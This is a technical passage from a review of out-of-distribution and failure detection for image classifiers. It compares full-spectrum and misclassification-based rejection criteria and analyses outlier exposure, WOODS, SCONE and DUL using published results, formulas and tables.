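For medical systems, the argument applies to X-rays from a new hospital once someone has checked that the model is accurate on them. Until then, sending them to a radiologist is a reasonable precaution. The argument does not apply to a CT scan given to a model built for X-rays. Rejecting a skin photograph with purple ink is justified as long as the classifier is much less accurate on such images, and the simplest remedy may be to clean the skin and take another photograph.

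## Rejecting wrong predictions instead of new classes

If low accuracy is the reason to refuse skin photographs with purple ink, a detector could target wrong predictions directly. Under this rival criterion, a system should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and refuse it otherwise. For example, if the classifier's only classes are dog and car, the system should accept a blurred photo of a dog when the classifier labels it "dog" and refuse the same photo when the classifier labels it "car". It should always refuse a photo of a wolf, because the classifier has no correct label for it.

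In *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao give each image $x$ with true class $y$ a target $z$ that depends on the classifier $f$:

$$z = +1 \ \text{ if } f(x) = y, \qquad z = -1 \ \text{ if } f(x) \neq y$$

The detector should accept images with $z = +1$ and reject the rest. Averly and Chao argue that this resolves the dispute over csID images. Full-spectrum detection is then the special case in which the classifier labels every ID and csID image correctly. Rejecting all csID images is correct if the classifier labels every ID image correctly and every csID image incorrectly, and real classifiers fall between these two cases.

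Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs that a model labels correctly its scope. They argue that OOD detection, in the broad sense that includes covariate shift, is a poor substitute for detecting inputs outside that scope, because a model can be right about unusual inputs and wrong about ordinary ones. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 93.7% accurate on the original test images and 80.4% accurate after a moderate increase in brightness. A detector that accepted all 10,000 originals and rejected all 10,000 brightened copies would therefore reject correct predictions about 80% of the time, and it would miss 630 of the 2,590 errors, about a quarter.

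*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft landing systems, takes up the same distinction. It defines a model's scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. This definition also suits models that estimate a quantity such as distance, whose estimates are never exactly right.

### How often the classifier is right about altered images

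The two criteria differ more the more mistakes a classifier makes. As mentioned earlier, the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues tested labels only about 35% of the 50,000 csID images correctly. The figure follows from its accuracy on all 95,000 known images and on the 45,000 clean ones:

$$\frac{0.5435 \times 95{,}000 - 0.7618 \times 45{,}000}{50{,}000} \approx 34.7\%$$

The result would be about 40% if the test used all three versions of ImageNet-V2. Either way, the classifier mislabels most of the csID images, although a full-spectrum detector should accept all of them.

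Accuracy also varies widely between datasets. Averly and Chao measured a ResNet-50's accuracy as 72.4% on ImageNet-V2, 36.2% on the renditions in ImageNet-R and 24.1% on sketches. The first two figures are too high to fit the OpenOOD average, perhaps because they tested ImageNet-R with only its own 200 classes, which makes the task easier. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, MSP accepted 71.6% of the renditions. Since the model classified only 36.2% of all renditions correctly, at least 49% of the accepted ones were misclassified.

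In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the detector refused 150 altered images of known classes. If the classifier labels 90% of such images correctly, the refusals lose 135 correct answers and prevent 15 wrong ones. At 35% accuracy, they lose about 52 correct answers and prevent about 98 wrong ones. These figures assume the refused images are no harder than the accepted ones. Detectors tend to refuse harder images, so the refusals probably lose fewer correct answers than this.

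With the ResNet-50's accuracies, the system in the example would give about 233 wrong answers: 158 on ordinary images, 65 on altered ones and 10 on images of unknown classes. A perfect detector of new classes would prevent only those 10.

### The risk-coverage curve

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, judge a detector by the errors that remain after it has refused some images. For a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of all images that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images with a wrong label:

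$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{received}}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{accepted with a wrong label}}{\text{accepted}}$$

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. It comes from selective classification, a field that studies, mostly on ordinary ID images, classifiers that may decline to answer.

Four of the twelve invented images used earlier to explain the test protocol belong to unknown classes. Of the other eight, the classifier correctly labels all four clean images and two of the four csID images.

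| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 7 | 2 | 58% | 29% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 4 | 83% | 40% |
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 100% | 50% |

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Accepting the twelve images one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, gives an AURC of 22.6%. Even a perfect ranking would give 17.3%, because half the labels are wrong and the system eventually has to accept them.

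AURC therefore measures the classifier and the detector together. Jaeger and colleagues want this because some methods change both. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate how likely a prediction is to be correct. Monte Carlo dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet was better at giving errors lower confidence than correct answers, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. Dropout combined with MSP had the better AURC, 6.70% against 7.27%.

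Jaeger and colleagues compared such methods on ordinary images, altered images and new classes. The table shows AURC for three scores with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | MSP | Max-logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 1.42% | 2.35% | 2.14% |
| Corrupted images | 6.90% | 7.90% | 8.34% |
| Unseen kinds of a known category | 7.00% | 8.61% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
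| New classes: house numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) was best on inputs from classes the classifier was trained on, while other scores did better on new classes. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no method that beat simple softmax scores over a realistic range of errors.

They also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. Computers often store probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds many very high confidences to exactly 1 and erases their order. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions from 85.85% to 94.90%. Some published advantages over MSP may partly reflect this rounding error.

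### Where the two criteria disagree

The criteria disagree about only one group of images:

| Image | Full-spectrum criterion | Failure criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, correct label | Accept | Accept |
| Known class, wrong label | Accept | Refuse |
| Unknown class | Refuse | Refuse |

Let $A_{RU}$ be the probability that a correctly labelled known image scores higher than an unknown one, $A_{WU}$ the same for a wrongly labelled known image, and $A_{RW}$ the probability that a correctly labelled known image scores higher than a wrongly labelled one. Counting pairs, as for pooled AUROC, gives

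$$A_{class} = a\,A_{RU} + (1-a)\,A_{WU}, \qquad A_{failure} = q\,A_{RU} + (1-q)\,A_{RW}$$

Here $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on the known images, and $q$ is the share of unknown images among the images a failure detector should refuse. A detector can raise the first AUROC by giving misclassified known images higher scores, but this lowers the second.

In the twelve-image example, suppose the score of a csID image with a wrong label rises from 0.60 to 0.78. The AUROC for separating known from unknown images then rises from 81.3% to 84.4%, while the AUROC for separating correct from wrong labels falls from 88.9% to 86.1%.

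Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky observed this effect on ImageNet. They mixed ImageNet-OOD with one set of known images at a time and measured how well each detector separated correct predictions from wrong ones. They counted every prediction on an unknown class as wrong.

| Detector | Clean ImageNet | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 80.8% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Max-logit | 84.1% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 72.6% |
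| Energy | 83.1% | 75.5% | 66.4% | 70.9% |
| ViM | 82.5% | 70.7% | 67.1% | 64.7% |
| ASH | 81.0% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 70.4% |
| KNN | 55.0% | 51.9% | 52.7% | 47.2% |

MSP was the best of the nine detectors on every set. On clean images it beat max-logit by 2.8 points, although max-logit had been 0.7 points better at detecting new classes. To find out why, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared how the two scores ranked each group of images. The rankings of unknown images were almost identical, and MSP ranked correctly labelled images slightly higher. Max-logit's advantage at detecting new classes came from ranking misclassified ImageNet images higher, which is the opposite of what a failure detector should do.

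The same scores can therefore give very different results under the two criteria. MSP's AUROC on renditions was below chance when the goal was to accept every rendition, but 76.1% when the goal was to reject the misclassified ones. Part of MSP's poor full-spectrum result comes from giving low confidence to renditions that the classifier misclassifies.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found the same pattern for the energy score. With a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and iNaturalist as the unknown data, energy beat MSP at OOD detection. But it separated correctly classified images from unknown ones no better than MSP. Its gain came from giving misclassified images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones.

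Their own method, SIRC, keeps MSP's ability to find errors and adds information from the features:

$$C = -(1 - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

$S_1$ is the MSP and $S_2$ is a feature score that tends to be lower for unknown images, such as the negative length of ViM's residual. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on ID data, and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation. For an image with an average $S_2$, the second bracket is about 1.05, so the result is nearly the same as MSP. For an image whose $S_2$ is six standard deviations below average, the bracket is about 21, so an MSP of 98% is treated like one of about 58%.

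In tests on ordinary images and new classes, SIRC consistently matched or beat MSP across many OOD datasets and convolutional networks. On csID images, its feature term could lead it to reject correct predictions, because a correctly classified drawing may still have very unusual features.

### Do detectors merely find misclassified images?

A detector could do well at OOD detection just by flagging inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested this with 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. It measured each of the three AUROCs from the formulas above separately. The table gives averages for three detectors.

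| Detector | Correct against unknown | Misclassified against unknown | Correct against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| Gram | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

The answer depends on the detector, since MSP responds strongly to whether the label is correct and Gram doesn't respond to it at all. With a classifier that is 76% accurate, the formula gives an AUROC for detecting new classes of about 85% for MSP and about 90% for Gram. For failure detection, however, MSP beats both other detectors at any share of unknown images, because it leads in the first and third columns.

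Gram's high figures call for some caution because they are averages that give handwritten digits, clothing and synthetic test images as much weight as natural photographs. On the near-OOD images in OpenOOD, Gram reached only 61.70%.

Krumpl and colleagues also asked whether more accurate classifiers detect new classes better. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level it fell slightly (rank correlation −0.08), but the correlation is so weak that accuracy barely predicts detection there. They attribute the fall to training methods such as Mixup, which compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits.

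Accuracy has a more direct effect under the failure criterion, because every correct label leaves one fewer error to catch. Jaeger and colleagues found that their vision transformer had a lower AURC than a convolutional network on nearly every dataset. The improvement came from better accuracy, since the two models ranked errors about equally well.

Averly and Chao report that the more accurate a classifier is on csID images, the easier it is to tell its correct predictions on them from its wrong ones. Their metric, the F1 score, partly guarantees this. It combines the share of accepted images that the classifier labels correctly with the share of correctly labelled images that the detector accepts. A useless detector that accepted every rendition would score 53% with the ResNet-50, which labels 36.2% of them correctly, and 75% with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which labels 60.6% correctly.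 The trend may still be real, but an AUROC for correct against wrong csID predictions would be better evidence.

The best detector also varies with the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet classifiers. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at finding misclassified images on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. But for detecting new classes on a convolutional network, energy and max-logit did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features did better on more distant ones. On vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly the main directions of the training features could reconstruct an image's features.

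They suggest that these differences depend on how tightly a network's features cluster around their class averages and how well those averages align with the final layer's weights. From eight such measurements, they predicted a shortlist of about eight promising scores for a network they had not used to fit the predictor. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single score used every time. This comparison favors the shortlist, since someone still has to pick its best member. The measurements helped, since random shortlists of the same size did worse. However, the predictions transferred well only between related convolutional networks.

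### Objections to the failure criterion

One objection is that results are hard to compare when the targets depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark should be the same for every classifier and detector. They were criticising a different design, in which the detector's own scores sort the unknown images into levels of difficulty, so two detectors are tested on different images at the same level. Failure detection has a milder version of this problem, because its targets change with the classifier but are the same for all post-hoc detectors on that classifier.

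Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that a method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect. AURC penalizes the extra errors, but a single AURC value doesn't show whether the classifier or the detector is responsible for them. The inputs that the detector should reject also change with every new classifier, whereas wolves remain an unknown class until someone adds them to the training data.

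A defender of the full-spectrum test could also object that the classifier may be right by luck. Suppose that noise has destroyed 100 photographs, half of dogs and half of cars, and that the classifier labels them all "dog". Under the failure criterion, the detector should accept the 50 dogs and reject the 50 cars, although nothing in the images distinguishes them. But this objection does little to support the full-spectrum rule, which requires the detector to accept all 100.

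*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the model's internal features lack the content on which its predictions normally rely, even if the output looks confident. A landing system could then reject an estimate that happened to be right but had no sound basis. The difficulty is establishing which features a prediction should rely on.

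The third objection is that detecting new classes has uses besides preventing errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky mention collecting data and training models that keep learning after deployment. A wildlife project that wants to add new species to its classifier needs photographs of those species, and misclassified photographs of familiar animals would hinder that work.

What a detector should reject depends on its purpose. In the 1,000-image example, with the ResNet-50's accuracies, a perfect failure detector would reject about 380 images, of which only 50 would show an unknown class, so it would be a poor tool for finding new species. A perfect detector of new classes would reject exactly those 50, but about 330 of the 950 predictions it accepted would be wrong, which would make it a poor safeguard for a diagnostic system.

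### Reporting both in one evaluation

One experiment can supply results for both criteria if it records the predicted label and the detector score for every image. Averly and Chao already report five groups separately: ID images classified correctly, ID images classified wrongly, csID images classified correctly, csID images classified wrongly, and images of unknown classes. Under the full-spectrum criterion, the detector is correct to accept any image in the first four groups. Under the failure criterion, it is instead correct to reject the wrongly classified images in those groups.

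Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images, instead of 95% of all ID images. Misclassified images tend to have low scores, so leaving them out raises the threshold. Every detector they tested therefore accepted fewer images of unknown classes, and MSP improved the most. The system also rejects more ID images, but most of the additional ones are misclassified.

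Some researchers leave out the disputed group. Jaeger and colleagues remove misclassified ID images when they test new classes, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare unknown images only with correctly classified ID images. This measures $A_{RU}$, which counts towards both criteria. But the same rule would discard about two thirds of the csID images in OpenOOD, and the results would no longer show how the system handles the images that are hardest to classify.

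Combining everything into one number requires a decision about costs. Xia and Bouganis assign a cost of $\beta$ to each accepted known image with a wrong label and $1-\beta$ to each accepted unknown image. If $n_R$, $n_W$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of accepted images in the three groups, the average cost of an accepted image is

$$R = \frac{\beta\, n_W + (1-\beta)\, n_U}{n_R + n_W + n_U}$$

Setting $\beta$ to one half weights both kinds of error equally, as in failure detection, while setting it to zero penalizes only the acceptance of images from unknown classes. A hospital can choose $\beta$ according to the harm each error does, but it usually won't know how many images of unknown classes to expect, and that number can also change the ranking of detectors.

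## Training one model to generalise and to detect

The detectors discussed so far take the classifier as given. Developers can also train the classifier itself to refuse. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, adds a set of images from unknown classes to the training data. The network still learns the right labels for the ordinary images, but for each outlier $\tilde{x}$ it learns to spread its probability evenly over the $K$ known classes:

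$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{class} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p(y=k \mid \tilde{x})\Big]$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is smallest when the model assigns every class a probability of $1/K$. After this training, unknown images tend to have a low MSP, which makes them easier to reject.

However, the network processes wolves and blurred dogs with the same weights. If the two activate similar features, a weight change that lowers the dog logit for a wolf will probably lower it for a blurred dog too. A small drop only reduces the model's confidence, but a larger one can change the predicted label. The risk is greater if the outliers include blurred dogs, which is hard to avoid when developers collect unlabelled images from the place where a system is used.

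### The damage from unlabelled mixtures

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* measures this damage on CIFAR-10. The network trains on labelled clean images and on an unlabelled mixture that imitates what a deployed system would receive. In the main experiment, the mixture is 40% clean CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added noise and 10% images from one unknown dataset. The table shows accuracy on noisy test images for each unknown dataset. WOODS is a 2022 method for learning from unlabelled mixtures, and SCONE is the paper's extension of it.

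| Training | House numbers | LSUN, cropped | Places365 | Textures | LSUN, resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.05% | 75.05% | 75.05% | 75.05% | 75.05% |
| Outlier exposure | 37.61% | 41.37% | 35.98% | 44.71% | 46.89% |
| WOODS | 52.76% | 76.90% | 54.58% | 83.14% | 78.75% |
| SCONE | 84.69% | 84.58% | 85.21% | 85.56% | 80.31% |

Outlier exposure lost between 28 and 39 points on every dataset, but it accepted only 0.84% of the house numbers, compared with 35.59% for the energy score on the ordinary classifier. WOODS lost accuracy with two of the five datasets and gained with the other three, so noisy images in the mixture do not always reduce accuracy. The paper does not explain why the unknown dataset makes such a difference.

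With house numbers as the unknown data, WOODS's score fell as the share of noisy images in the mixture grew. It was 76.44% with none, 73.65% when they made up a tenth, 65.55% at a fifth and 52.76% at a half. The paper suggests that a larger share means a more severe shift, but the experiment varies only the number of noisy images, not how noisy each one is. A simpler explanation is that the training pushes more noisy images towards rejection.

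The caption of the main results gives the proportions as 50% unknown and 10% noisy images, which differ from those in the text. The caption is probably wrong, because the results are identical to those of another experiment in the paper with 50% noisy images.

### From WOODS to SCONE

WOODS treats an image as unknown if its energy is above zero. It is trained to reject as much of the unlabelled mixture as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the labelled clean images and still classifying them well. This works when the mixture contains only clean and unknown images, because the clean ones resemble the labelled images and so the 5% limit protects them too. The limit doesn't protect noisy images of known classes, such as dogs, so if the mixture contains them, WOODS can learn to reject them too.

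The paper reports that WOODS rejected 58.49% of a held-out mixture, half of which was noisy images. Unknown images account for at most 10 percentage points of that figure, and rejecting 5% of the clean images accounts for another two. The remaining 46 or so points must be noisy images, so by this estimate WOODS rejected about 93% of the noisy images.

SCONE adds a margin $\eta$, a negative number, to the first constraint:

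$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[E_\theta(\tilde{x}_i) \leq 0]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[E_\theta(x_j) \geq \eta] \leq \alpha, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_j) \neq y_j] \leq \tau$$

The $\tilde{x}_i$ are images from the mixture, and the $x_j$ are clean images with labels $y_j$. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives WOODS. With $\eta = -10$, nearly all clean images must have an energy below −10, although the rejection threshold stays at zero. Energies that low require large logits, and a noisy image of a dog with features similar to those of clean dog images should receive larger logits too. In practice, smooth functions replace the counts so that gradient descent can solve the problem.

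The paper proves that this works in a simplified case with two classes. Let $g(x)$ be the difference between the two logits, with the logits set to $g/2$ and $-g/2$. The energy is then

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{g(x)/2} + e^{-g(x)/2}\right)$$

The sum in the brackets is at most $2e^{|g(x)|/2}$, so an energy below $\eta$ implies $|g(x)| > -2\eta - 2\log 2$. A clean image with low energy is therefore far from the boundary between the two classes.

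Now suppose that every noisy image lies within a distance $\delta$ of a clean image of the same class in feature space. Suppose also that $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Moving from the clean image to the noisy one then changes $g$ by at most $L\delta$, which is too little to change its sign if

$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

The noisy image then has the correct label and an energy below zero, so the system accepts it. For example, if $L = 2$ and $\delta = 3$, the margin $\eta$ must be below about −3.7. At $\eta = -4$, a clean image of a dog has a logit difference of at least 6.6, and noise can reduce that difference by at most 6.

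The proof treats $L$ as fixed, but a network can also lower its energies by multiplying all its logits by the same factor. This multiplies $L$ by that factor too and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. SCONE must do more than rescale the logits, since accuracy on noisy images rose, but the proposition does not show what else SCONE does.

More seriously, half of the guarantee also applies to unknown images. A wolf image within $\delta$ of a clean dog image would have an energy below zero, so the system would accept it. The method therefore needs altered images of known classes to lie closer to the clean images than unknown images do. The ImageNet results discussed earlier give little reason to expect this, since most detectors ranked photographs of new classes above sketches and other renditions of known ones. The five unknown datasets in the CIFAR-10 experiments contain digits, textures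 and scenes, so they do not test SCONE on near-OOD images.

To support the assumption, the paper cites a plot in which the features of clean and noisy images lie close together. But the plot shows the features after training with SCONE, and the same images were less well aligned after training with WOODS, so the closeness seems to be partly a result of SCONE itself.

### What the margin costs

The next table shows the effect of the margin with house numbers as the unknown data. The threshold for FPR95 is again set on clean test images.

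| Margin $\eta$ | Noisy accuracy | Clean accuracy | FPR95 | Share of mixture rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% | 58.49% |
| −1 | 55.55% | 94.88% | 2.56% | 57.53% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 95.00% | 3.19% | 55.54% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% | 17.30% |
| −20 | 84.57% | 94.81% | 19.04% | 16.23% |
| −50 | 84.56% | 94.83% | 19.24% | 16.20% |

Most of the improvement comes between −2 and −10. The paper reports no results for margins in between, so −5 might offer a better compromise. Beyond −10, accuracy stays the same while detection gets worse. Developers can locate this improvement without labels by looking for a sudden drop in the share of the mixture that the model rejects.

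At $\eta = -10$, with the threshold at zero energy, the model rejected 17.30% of the mixture. If this included all the unknown images, the model rejected at most 15% of the noisy ones, a large improvement on WOODS. The paper does not report how many noisy images pass the threshold used for FPR95.

SCONE was also tested with 19 types of corruption, one at a time, again with house numbers as the unknown data. On average, accuracy on the corrupted images was 81.7% for WOODS and 90.3% for SCONE, while FPR95 rose from 1.6% to 7.6%. The benefit and the cost did not always occur together:

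| Corruption | WOODS accuracy | SCONE accuracy | WOODS FPR95 | SCONE FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 38.22% | 69.32% | 1.63% | 12.80% |
| Zoom blur | 69.15% | 90.87% | 0.38% | 7.72% |
| Brightness | 94.86% | 94.93% | 1.24% | 1.41% |
| Defocus blur | 94.76% | 94.86% | 0.88% | 11.19% |

With defocus blur, the margin made detection much worse and barely increased accuracy. WOODS already classified those images well, so accuracy had little room to improve.

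On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SCONE reached 65.34% accuracy on noisy images, compared with 44.46% for WOODS. Its detection of iNaturalist plants was worse, with an FPR95 of 27.13% compared with 10.50%. The comparison does not include an ordinary classifier, so it shows that SCONE recovers much of the accuracy lost with WOODS, but not that it generalises better than ordinary training.

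### Learning the shift in advance

SCONE's mixture contains the same kind of noise as the test images, and its unknown images come from the same dataset as the unknown test images. Without noisy images in the mixture, accuracy on noisy test images was 76.52%, almost the same as for WOODS and only slightly above ordinary training. It rose to 86.18% when noisy images made up 90% of the mixture. The improvement therefore comes from unlabelled examples of the shift, and there is no evidence that a model trained on noise would be accurate on foggy images.

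The margin may not explain all of the improvement either. WOODS has no margin, yet it reached 83.14% when the unknown images were textures. Perhaps training on noisy images helps by itself, as long as it does not push the model too strongly towards rejecting them.

SCONE had examples of the unknown images, but it did not always detect them better than methods that had none. On Textures, its FPR95 was 37.15%, compared with 15.00% for the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary classifier. On cropped LSUN scenes, its FPR95 was 10.23%, compared with 5.90% for ViM.

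A camera that has been in use for a month will have recorded many examples of local weather and lighting, and SCONE can train on them without labels. SCONE is much less suited to the first day after a hospital replaces its scanner, when the new scanner has produced few images.

### The "sensitive-robust" dilemma

In those experiments, WOODS did no harm when the mixture contained no noisy images, but *The Best of Both Worlds* found that outliers can do harm even without added noise. It calls the conflict a "sensitive-robust dilemma" because a detector should be sensitive to new classes, while a classifier should be robust to changes in appearance. The table shows the paper's results for CIFAR-10 with two sets of training outliers. Accuracy is measured on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, and FPR95 is averaged over six unknown datasets. DUL is the paper's own method.

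| Training | Accuracy, ImageNet outliers | FPR95, ImageNet outliers | Accuracy, TIN-597 outliers | FPR95, TIN-597 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with energy score | 87.35% | 32.45% | 87.35% | 32.45% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.57% | 6.63% | 80.51% | 11.60% |
| Energy training | 79.03% | 3.61% | 83.67% | 19.36% |
| SCONE | 78.80% | 7.02% | 84.68% | 8.02% |
| DUL | 88.01% | 5.89% | 87.93% | 6.87% |

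These accuracies are not comparable with those in the SCONE paper, partly because the network here is wider. The comparison also disadvantages SCONE, because it was trained here without the noisy images it is meant to learn from.

Some of the accuracy loss in the first column may come from outliers that belong to the classifier's own classes. The paper describes that outlier set as a reduced-size version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, which include many breeds of dog. If nobody removed them, outlier exposure trained a classifier with a "dog" class to be uncertain about photographs of dogs. TIN-597 avoids this problem because Zhang and colleagues removed classes related to CIFAR when they built it. All three older methods in the table lost less accuracy with TIN-597, but they still lost some, so overlapping classes cannot be the whole explanation.

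The damage also depends on how much weight the outliers receive. In a separate experiment with energy training, a weight of 0.0001 lowered FPR95 from 20.57% to 14.69% without increasing the error rate on noisy images. A weight of 0.1 lowered FPR95 further, to 6.11%, but raised the error rate on those images from 9.55% to 24.38%.

On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure barely reduced accuracy on noisy images, from 74.84% with ordinary training to 74.75%. But it also did not improve detection. Its FPR95 was 53.62%, compared with 51.94% for the energy score on the ordinary classifier. The loss in accuracy may have been small because the outliers changed the model so little.

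### What the theorem assumes

The paper supports the dilemma with a lower bound on the classification loss for csID images. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{csID} \;\geq\; C - \mathbb{E}_{OOD}\sqrt{2\,(\mathcal{L}_{out} - \log K)} - 2d$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{out}$ is the outlier-exposure loss on unknown test images. When the model is completely uncertain about them, this loss equals $\log K$ and the square root is zero. So better detection raises the lower bound on the loss for csID images.

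The quantity $d$ measures how differently a model can treat csID and OOD images. It is the largest amount by which the rate of disagreement between two classifiers of the same kind can be higher on csID images than on OOD images. If $d$ is small, a model that is uncertain about OOD images must also be uncertain about csID images.

The bound is informative only when $d$ is small. The proof implies $C = 1 - 2/K$ for a network that can output equal probabilities, so $C$ is 0.8 for ten classes. Suppose that a tenth of the OOD images are indistinguishable from csID images and the rest are easy to separate. Two flexible classifiers could then disagree on all the csID images and on only that tenth of the OOD images, so $d$ would be 0.9. The bound would be −1 at best, but the loss is never negative anyway. The bound would exceed zero only if more than 60% of the OOD images were indistinguishable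 from csID images.

The paper argues, with examples, that $d$ should be limited because some unknown images closely resemble known ones. A few lookalikes are not enough to establish this, though, and the paper does not measure $d$. The unknown images in its CIFAR experiments are house numbers, textures and scenes. A network can easily tell most of these from noisy photographs of animals and vehicles, so the theorem is unlikely to explain the losses in the table. Where the theorem does apply, csID and OOD images are too similar for any detector to separate well, however it is trained.

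The theorem also concerns classification loss rather than accuracy. A classifier that gives a noisy image of a dog a probability of 11% for "dog" and about 9.9% for each of nine other classes has a high loss but still predicts the right label. The measured accuracies are better evidence of a conflict than the proof is.

For energy training, the paper gives an argument about gradients instead of a theorem. Raising an outlier's energy lowers its largest logit most, which tends to level the logits and make the prediction uncertain. With ImageNet outliers, the average entropy (uncertainty) of predictions on csID images rose from 0.11 to 1.05. With TIN-597 it rose only to 0.14, but accuracy still fell by almost four points, so uncertain outputs explain only part of the loss of accuracy.

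### Separating the label from the refusal

The paper's remedy, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), changes how strongly the model supports its prediction without changing the prediction. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each set of class probabilities is. The predicted probability of class $k$ is its mean under this distribution, $\alpha_k / \alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_k$.

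With two classes, the values (90, 10) and (0.9, 0.1) both give a 90% probability of "dog". The distribution is concentrated around 90% in the first case but spread out in the second, so the model has little support for that figure in the second case. A detector can use this spread without changing the predicted label.

DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{class} + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\lambda \max(0,\, h_0 + m - h) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)\big]$$

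The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images. The second term uses the spread for an outlier before fine-tuning, $h_0$, and after it, $h$. This term is zero once the spread has grown by $m$. The third term penalises any change from the original class probabilities $p_0$ to the new ones $p$.

The Dirichlet distribution may matter less than the last term. For ImageNet-200, the method measures the spread by $\alpha_0$, which it computes by setting negative logits to zero and summing the exponentials. If no logit is negative, the logarithm of $\alpha_0$ equals the negative energy. Adding the last term to ordinary energy training gave an accuracy of 87.45% on noisy CIFAR-10 images and an FPR95 of 6.17%, close to DUL's results, although clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The same term helped outlier exposure much less. It restored accuracy to 87.41%, but FPR95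 rose to 29.56%, because outlier exposure detects unknown images by flattening the probabilities that the term protects.

DUL preserves the ability to generalise but hardly improves it. With ImageNet outliers, its error averaged 23.71% over 15 types of corruption on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.64% for ordinary training and 32.42% for outlier exposure. Its detection was good, but energy training had a lower FPR95 with the same outliers.

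The claim to have removed the conflict holds for accuracy, but a full-spectrum system must also accept the images it classifies correctly. The paper measures the spread for CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise. With DUL, it rose from −21.23 for clean images to −15.47 at a noise level of 6 and −14.58 at a level of 10. The highest possible value for ten classes is $-\log 9!$, about −12.8, so the noisy images had moved most of the way to the maximum. A threshold chosen on clean images would probably reject many of them, even when DUL classifies them correctly.

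### Augmented training images

Data augmentation does not use outliers. Developers alter the training images and keep their labels, so the network learns to classify a dog in odd colours as a dog. AugMix, for instance, blends several randomly altered copies of an image and trains the network to give consistent predictions for them. Zhang and colleagues tested six augmentation methods in the full-spectrum test on ImageNet. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for four of the resulting classifiers.

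| Training | Accuracy on all known images | SHE | GradNorm | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.35% | 61.21 / 83.04 | 62.70 / 83.49 | 60.79 / 72.32 |
| AugMix | 57.46% | 69.66 / 83.06 | 67.10 / 81.29 | 63.14 / 74.62 |
| DeepAugment | 57.82% | 68.27 / 78.85 | 65.66 / 76.27 | 63.51 / 75.40 |
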